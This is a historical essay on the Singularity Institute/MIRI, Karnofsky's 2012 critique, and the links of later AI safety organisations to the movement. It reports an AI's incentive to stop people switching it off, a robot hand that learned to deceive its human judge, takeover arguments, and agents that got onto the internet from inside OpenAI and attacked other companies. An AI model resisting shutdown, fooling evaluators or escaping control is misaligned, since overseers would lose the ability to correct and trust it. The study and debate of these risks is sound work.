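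On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky gave his full reasons in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that the Institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make a catastrophe more likely. Luke Muehlhauser, who had started as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered.

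**A Friendly AI would itself be dangerous.** Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had built a superintelligence and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its good intentions. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. After decades of learning to prove that codes are secure, cryptographers still find errors in their proofs or discover that their definition of security was wrong. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them, and that the Institute proposed to stake the world on an untested theory.

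Yudkowsky replied in June that no proof was supposed to guarantee safety. A proof could show that an AI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself, but the builders would still have to choose the right goals. He thought choosing them was very hard but not endless, because the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. With two hundred years to work and no penalty for a wrong guess, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome". Here he conceded much of Karnofsky's argument, which was that there would be a penalty for a wrong guess. He made a stronger point when he asked how anyone could know in advance that a hundred experts would miss something.

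**A tool would be safer than an agent.** Karnofsky noticed that the Institute always imagined an AI as an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out. Most software is a tool. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. It has no aim that it could advance by tricking the driver. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent program could work the same way, and could even help people design a safe agent later.

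Yudkowsky thought "just make suggestions" was only a phrase until somebody turned it into mathematics, and that it would then cause trouble in several places:

- **The search.** No program can examine every possible plan, so it needs shortcuts, and its suggestions depend on them. People needed decades of research and new computer programs to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. A machine that outdid them would have to invent programs of its own.
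- **The explanation.** A tool might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a protein to cure cancer, and no human could check whether it would work.
- **The effect of the advice.** One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and kills himself. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the forecast was accurate.

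He concluded that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent. He also denied that most software waits for permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares far faster than anyone could approve the orders.

Karnofsky answered that developers routinely find ways to make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and explaining any one of its predictions would be much harder than explaining a route on a map.

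Muehlhauser added an argument about incentives. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument and thought that such a reckless team would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop it. Later events partly supported both men. The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected, but companies soon gave the same kind of model the means to act because customers would pay for it.

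Karnofsky argued that the Institute's scenario was too specific, because its work would matter only if general AI arrived in a sudden jump. He expected specialised programs to change the world first, so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. If a machine built on the theory also had less than a 10 percent chance of turning out well, the chance that the theory would both matter and lead to a good outcome would be below 1 percent.

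Muehlhauser replied that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people liked. There was useful research to do on this, and it might take a long time, so people should start. This argument did not depend on a sudden jump, but he thought the change could be quick even without an intelligence explosion. If computers become powerful enough for AI before anyone writes the software, its owners can copy the first working AI onto billions of machines as soon as it exists.

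This version is easier to believe, and events have supported its first two steps better than the Institute's old picture of one AI in a basement. But it weakens the case for giving to the Institute in particular. Karnofsky pointed out that a small group with a narrow task can show that nobody else is doing it, whereas a group that claims to work on the whole problem of AI has to be exceptionally good.

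### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky did not think the Singularity Institute was well suited to its mission. Thiel and Kurzweil were its best-known supporters, but he judged from their Summit talks that neither agreed with its views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation, and Kurzweil trusted strong institutions and openness to keep AI safe. Karnofsky also saw no achievements to support the staff's belief that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but said that good essays about basketball would not show that their writer could play. The theft also troubled him, as did how little time the staff spent on AI research.

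Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a gift even if the Institute had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too. Karnofsky advised people who cared about human extinction to put their money aside in a fund until a better organisation appeared.

Muehlhauser accepted most of the criticism of the Institute's management. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he said that since September 2011 the Institute had gained a strategic plan, a working database of donors, monthly reports, and three or four people who regularly checked its bank accounts. Most of this, he said, was in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that it had never asked them for advice. He defended the essays and conferences as preparation for a serious research team, which he said would need a few million dollars a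 year and mathematicians who cared about the problem.

Yudkowsky said he had always known he could not run an organisation. He had relied on other people to do it, and donations had kept the Institute alive until it found Muehlhauser. If Yudkowsky was right, the Institute would have closed before it improved if donors had followed Karnofsky's advice a few years earlier. But Muehlhauser thought money had not been the obstacle, because many of the improvements cost almost nothing. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was close to what Karnofsky had said.

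Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and Muehlhauser sent him 13,940. GiveWell still didn't recommend the Institute, but donations to it rose by half in 2012 and by a third in 2013.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

On 6 December 2012 Kurzweil's Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. One supporter, Joshua Fox, was pleased and said the conference had always been "off-topic" for the Institute. The tax filings show $698,130 from sales of assets in 2012 and 2013, which fits the timing of the Summit's sale, although the total may include other sales. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its old form.

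The sale also led the Institute to change its name. On 30 January, it explained that it had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013). It chose Machine Intelligence Research Institute after asking researchers, who said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. General names also last longer, since an organisation's work may change. The Institute said its mission was the same, although it rewrote the statement of purpose on its tax forms that year.

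Some supporters regretted the change of name. One of them, in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, said the dislike of the change came from nostalgia. Another suggested, as a test, imagining that the organisation had always been called MIRI and had just decided to rename itself the Singularity Institute.

MIRI's work changed more than its mission. It had already handed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Anissimov, who had publicised the Institute for most of the time since 2004, left in January 2013. When the new website opened in February, MIRI (2013) described a shift away from "movement-building". In April, Muehlhauser said MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI's spending fell by almost half that year.

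The mathematical work had begun just before the sale, at a workshop on logic and probability from 11 to 18 November 2012. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California at Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google (MIRI, 2013). They were working on how an AI that rewrites itself can trust a successor that reasons as it does, a problem Hibbard had pointed towards in 2005.

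The group tried replacing certainty with probability, but a system that knows its own probabilities exactly runs into a paradox when it considers the sentence G, defined as "The system gives G a probability below one half."

1. If the system gives G less than one half, it knows that G is true, so it should give G a probability of 1.
2. If it gives G one half or more, it knows that G is false, so it should give G a probability of 0.
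3. Both cases contradict themselves, so no probability will do.

The paradox disappears if the system can determine its own probabilities only to within some error, which can be arbitrarily small but never zero. It can then assign G a probability of exactly one half. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half, but it cannot determine whether the probability is slightly below one half. This result removed one obstacle to a theory of self-trust but gave no guidance on what goals an AI should have.

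MIRI held several more such workshops in 2013. In October Karnofsky talked to Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again and asked what exactly Christiano was doing. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the answer was that Christiano was still developing the work from the first workshop. Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and that he might post the first draft on Facebook.

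## 2010 to 2026: what later AI safety organisations took from the movement

Paul Christiano, whose work Karnofsky had asked about, joined OpenAI in 2017. That year he was the lead author of a paper on training machines from human judgements. His co-authors included Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR in 2023. In 2024 the American government made him head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute.

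Other claims of descent from the movement rest on weaker evidence. Personal links and payments usually leave a record. The influence of a shared text is harder to judge, because a founder who read one influential book probably read many others. Resemblance is the weakest evidence, since two groups can reach the same idea separately.

### DeepMind

Legg worked for Ben Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000 and later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war for a Foresight Institute conference. Legg's doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence" (2008), won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate.

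In the thesis, Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected score, between 0 and 1, in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any real test is an approximation. The definition resembles Yudkowsky's "optimization process" because both measure a mind by its effects. But Hutter and Legg built theirs on Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction from the 1960s, so in this case the movement and the university researchers reached similar ideas separately.

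Legg spoke about such measures at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, spoke there about what AI researchers could learn from the brain. The two were starting DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and wanted to meet Peter Thiel, whose investment fund soon invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn also invested.

The movement gave DeepMind an introduction and early money when few investors would fund general AI, but it did not supply the science. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London. The program that made DeepMind famous by learning to play Atari games combined neural networks with a learning method from Christopher Watkins's 1989 Cambridge doctorate.

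Legg also shared the Institute's fear. In 2011 he said on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, and he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Like Goertzel, he still chose to try to build human-level AI.

### Oxford, Berkeley and the funders

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg worked there, and the institute backed the blog Overcoming Bias when it began. The philosopher Émile Torres said in a 2023 discussion, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

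The two institutes also did research together. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute asked how to build an AI that would let people switch it off. Suppose an AI expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if somebody presses its off button. It then has a reason to stop them. If its designers add 8 points to the second outcome, it expects the same score either way and loses that reason. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, and might build a successor without one. The four researchers didn't find a solution. Researchers at the large AI companies still use the word "corrigible".

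Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the movement's arguments about intelligence explosions, takeoff speeds and badly chosen goals to readers unlikely to have read the SL4 mailing list. Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after years of friction with the university administration.

The Center for Applied Rationality descends most directly from the movement. Anna Salamon and others from the Institute's circle set it up in 2012 to teach the skills that LessWrong discussed. The Future of Life Institute has a narrower link. Tallinn founded it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others, and some of its first research grants, which Elon Musk largely paid for, went to MIRI. The Future of Life Institute now works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its slogan is "Fighting for a human future", whereas the transhumanists had wanted technology to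 take people beyond human limits.

Effective altruists helped fund the Institute, now called MIRI. Holden Karnofsky advised against giving to it in 2012, but he changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and by June 2022 his organisation, Open Philanthropy, had given MIRI almost $15 million. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made its first grant, $500,000 in 2016. Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and later worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

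### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so somebody other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, should do it first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Altman's reasoning matches Vinge's of 1993, but anyone in a competitive business could have reached the same conclusion independently.

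There is better evidence that Altman read the movement's books. He recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog in early 2015. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop, so the tweet should be treated with caution, although the remark about DeepMind fits the record of the 2010 Summit. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further and states that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found the company. The canon was one influence, but the research came from elsewhere. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, had studied neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto.

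Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who took part in the Truthdig discussion, said the company "got hundreds of millions of dollars from Effective Altruism". Most of that was an investment of about $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares to repay creditors. The money helped the young company a great deal, but Amazon and Google later invested billions.

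| Organisation | Best evidence of a link | Grade | Main root elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality | People from the Institute founded it | Personal link | Psychology of judgement |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom and Sandberg were active transhumanists | Personal link | Academic philosophy |
| DeepMind | Legg's work for Goertzel; Thiel and Tallinn invested | Personal link and money | Neuroscience and reinforcement learning |
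| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded it | Personal link and money | Physicists' campaigns against nuclear weapons |
| Open Philanthropy | It paid MIRI and hired Muehlhauser | Money and personal link | Charity evaluation |
| Anthropic | Tallinn led its first round; Amodei worked with Christiano | Money and personal link | Machine learning |
| OpenAI | Altman recommended Bostrom's book | Shared text | Machine learning |

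### What came from the universities

People feared machines like these before the movement existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that as machines grow more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Wiener had been writing about the dangers of automation since the 1940s, before Good gave his lecture in 1959.

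The technology also owes little to the movement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that neuroscientists and psychologists introduced the first artificial neural networks and that university researchers formalised much of how AI systems learn. In 2000, Yudkowsky planned to write a mind by hand. The companies instead adopted the academic method, in which engineers write a learning procedure and the network learns its own way to do the task.

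Christiano's 2017 paper shows how the two traditions met. He and his colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without giving it a formula for one:

1. The robot moves about, and a program shows a person two short clips of it.
2. The person picks the clip that looks more like a backflip.
3. A neural network learns to score every moment so that the preferred clips get higher totals. If clip A totals a and clip B totals b, the network takes the chance that the person prefers A to be eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Totals of 2 and 1 give 73 percent.
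4. The robot practises to raise its score, and the program shows the person new clips.

The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the formula used in step 3 in 1952, and reinforcement learning, used in step 4, was a long-established academic subject. Christiano brought the question of how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down. OpenAI later used this kind of training to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

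The experiments also ran into the problem Yudkowsky had described to Bill Hibbard in 2003. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. It is still unknown whether a more capable AI would do the same with human happiness.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and four others, made AI safety easier for ordinary machine-learning researchers to accept. It discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess, and argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking a superintelligence. The paper also implicitly broke with MIRI, which thought that methods tested on weak systems would probably fail on strong ones.

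Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that the share on AI safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (nearly 1,300). Of the safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78 percent of papers on AI ethics. Race was mentioned in 8 of 2,182 safety papers. The difference between the two fields is partly a result of the method, because each paper could go into only one class and the definition of "ethics" already included discrimination. The study also looked at the 254 papers about race, which is a fairer test, and found that 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

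In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think it is best to define AI safety research simply as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, although many researchers speak as if the field were only about future catastrophes. The field probably took that narrower usage from the movement, since the Institute used "safe" to mean that the world survives.

### MIRI after 2013

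MIRI spent the years after its name change on mathematics. Its best-known result, logical induction (2016), continued the 2012 workshop's work on self-trust. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited sum.

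This condition implies that the prices settle down over time and reflect patterns before anyone has proved them. For example, a logical inductor would give about a 10 percent chance that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, until it had time to compute the digit. It would also learn roughly what its own probabilities are. But the known algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no bearing on what an AI should want.

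In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private, and two years later it said that this work had largely failed. Yudkowsky became openly pessimistic, and in March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the training of the most powerful AI systems. Since 2024 MIRI has put public advocacy and policy ahead of technical research. Its research now includes a team that studies how countries could verify an agreement to stop such training.

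Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its argument keeps most of the 2008 chapter and adds a reason to think that modern methods make the problem worse:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training them and do not write their goals, so they can't choose those goals precisely.
2. A system can behave well in training for reasons that stop applying once it is much more powerful.
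3. A superintelligence with goals even slightly different from those its makers intended would have a use for the matter and energy people need to live.
4. It would win any conflict, so its makers would get no second try.

Many AI researchers disagree with the second step. They think that companies will find and fix bad goals in weaker systems first, and that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think those lessons will fail once a system is able to take over. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building such a system.

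*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, proposes international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Yudkowsky had once challenged supporters of regulation to name an enforceable rule, and he now proposes one that needs every major power to cooperate. He used to prefer that a small group act alone, but he gave that up because he no longer believed that anyone, including MIRI, was close to building a friendly superintelligence.

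A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that its admirers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress that January. They also described AI agents that got onto the internet from inside OpenAI and began attacking other companies in July. These incidents support the first step of the book's argument, since OpenAI had not wanted its agents to do this. They are much weaker evidence for the last step, because people found out and responded.

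### What became of the blogs and groups

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and the World Transhumanist Association began calling itself Humanity+ in 2008. WorldChanging shut down in 2010. Fight Aging! and Next Big Future outlasted most of the other blogs, and Reason, who writes Fight Aging!, co-founded a biotechnology company. George Dvorsky became a journalist at Gizmodo.

Among other members of the movement, Max More ran the cryonics company Alcor for most of the 2010s, and Ray Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012. In 2017 Goertzel launched SingularityNET, a marketplace where people buy AI services with a cryptocurrency. Soon after leaving the Institute, Michael Anissimov became a spokesman for neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy.

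In *Extropia's Children Redux*, a collection of links to his seven-part history, Evans (2023) traces rationalism, cryptocurrency, effective altruism and modern thinking about AI to the Extropians' mailing list. The claim is strongest for rationalism, because Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson encountered the list's ideas before they blogged together. It also holds up well for cryptocurrency, since subscribers included Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, who received the first Bitcoin payment. It is weak for effective altruism, whose founders came from elsewhere. Two hedge-fund analysts started GiveWell in 2007, and in 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, using arguments from Peter Singer, started a society for people who pledged a tenth of their income.

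### Old words in new documents

The term "superintelligence" has reached governments. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) described its provisions as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all of these for a system far less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom wrote about.

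The use of "superintelligence" can also be a matter of diplomacy. The American account of a summit with China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026). These governments use the word more as a name for the most advanced AI, whatever its level, than for the movement's idea of a mind far above any human's.

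Company documents use "recursive self-improvement" in a sense closer to the original, though they follow Good's version rather than Yudkowsky's seed AI. OpenAI and Anthropic measure a company-wide process in which AI systems write code and run experiments that help people train the next model. The existing model does not rewrite itself. Good's machine also designed a successor, but it needed no human help.

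The word "singularity" appears less often in formal documents. Altman used it in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". He then predicted what AI would be able to do in each of the next few years, although Vinge's event horizon is supposed to make such predictions impossible. The gradual change he described is Kurzweil's version of the singularity.

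Even the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has changed. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the companies building it have no agreed definition, and quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine could meet that definition and do badly on Legg's, which gives no extra weight to work that people would pay for.

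### Eugenics and the "TESCREAL bundle"

Torres and Gebru have offered the most hostile account of this descent. They began using the word TESCREAL in 2023 and published their paper in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's hope of remaking the universe with technology, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to the question of why companies want general AI at all. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument, which runs roughly like this:

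1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Some of them also developed transhumanism.
2. In the 1990s a second wave hoped to do it with genetic engineering and other technology, and the seven ideologies grew up around that hope.
3. The seven share members, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, and an obsession with IQ.
4. Billionaires who hold such views pay for the race to general AI.
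5. Nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build systems for particular tasks instead.

The first step has a solid basis, because Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the shared word does not establish that people who wanted to live longer in the 1990s were following him. The overlap in membership and some of the attitudes are easy to document. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. The message is evidence about Bostrom and about what was tolerated on the list, but it would take much more to show what the thousands of other participants thought.

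The fourth step is the weakest. Jaiswal's summary lists Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Musk, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and the investor Marc Andreessen among the billionaires who have contributed tens of billions of dollars. That total combines investments made for profit with gifts made out of conviction. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic while also giving to people who wanted those companies to be careful, and Andreessen opposes most of what those people propose. Gebru and Torres accept that many who work on general AI don't hold the views in the bundle. If so, the race might continue for commercial reasons even if everyone in the movement gave up.

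MIRI is an awkward case for Torres's argument, since it belongs to the TESCREAL bundle but wants the AI race to end. Torres answers in the Truthdig discussion that pessimists such as Yudkowsky imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies as the optimists, and differ only over how likely AI is to kill everyone first. This fairly describes what Yudkowsky has hoped for since 1996, but it doesn't explain who is paying for the data centres.

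Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine close to effective altruism, agrees that the label picks out assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the label's seven ideas as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within thirty years would put it first, with or without longtermism. That is true of people who expect the danger soon, but longtermism matters more when the risk is small or far away.

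James Hughes, who organised the World Transhumanist Association, answered the critics of "TESCREAL" from the left with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh. In a 2023 essay they called the bundle a kind of conspiracy theory that joins incompatible philosophies and leaves out the many socialists who have been futurists. They discussed it again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), whose programme notes also list the limits of "bourgeois futurism" as a topic. Hughes has a stake in the matter, but his Association did exist partly because transhumanists disagreed about politics. Another reply, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian theology. Like the argument it answers, it relies on an idea's ancestry, which doesn't settle whether the idea is true.

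The fifth step does not depend on this history. Whether engineers can test a general system well enough to sell it is a technical question, and someone who thinks the talk of eugenics is unfair could still agree with Gebru on that question. The acronym may have made such agreement harder. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, people now sometimes use it for any belief system they associate with Big Tech.

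### Other histories

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier drew finer distinctions three years earlier. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, takes her title from Yudkowsky's essay and studies mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s. She finds three ideas of how a posthuman future would come about:

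- **Promethean:** individuals with unlimited liberty remake themselves.
- **Spontaneous:** the market brings together knowledge that no planner could have.
- **Scalar:** somebody rationally adds up everyone's interests over the very long term.

Taillandier calls all three liberal and places them among postwar attempts to work out what liberalism could still promise. The three also conflict. Max More's "spontaneous order" fits the second, while Yudkowsky's plan for a machine that extrapolates everyone's wishes looks like the third and would have appalled many Extropians. On this reading, the quarrels among transhumanists were real political disagreements, and grouping them into a single bundle hides this. She studies what people wrote, so her article can't show how much their ideas influenced companies.

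*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community" in the present field, a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members produce and pass on ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from others in the community, join an AI company and then post research on the community's forums. One of those forums is LessWrong, where the Institute had found many of its fellows.

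This account explains how the movement could have great influence with few members and little scientific success. It also explains the risk that people who learn, publish and look for funding inside one community will seldom meet an informed opponent. But a shared culture is common in science, and physicists also train one another, so it matters more whether outsiders can check the results. They can repeat the backflip experiment, but they can do much less to check a claimed probability that AI will cause human extinction.

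The argument about AI safety's origins became more heated in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In the personal essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) starts from Coxon's resignation letter and accuses the rationalist community of having fostered "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science" and a liking for autocracy. Duncan thinks this history matters because the community's alumni now ask the public to trust them on AI. The history is reasonable to weigh when deciding whom to put in charge of testing or regulation, but it has less bearing on Coxon's warning, which came from someone who had spent three years helping to make the models at OpenAI and Anthropic more capable.
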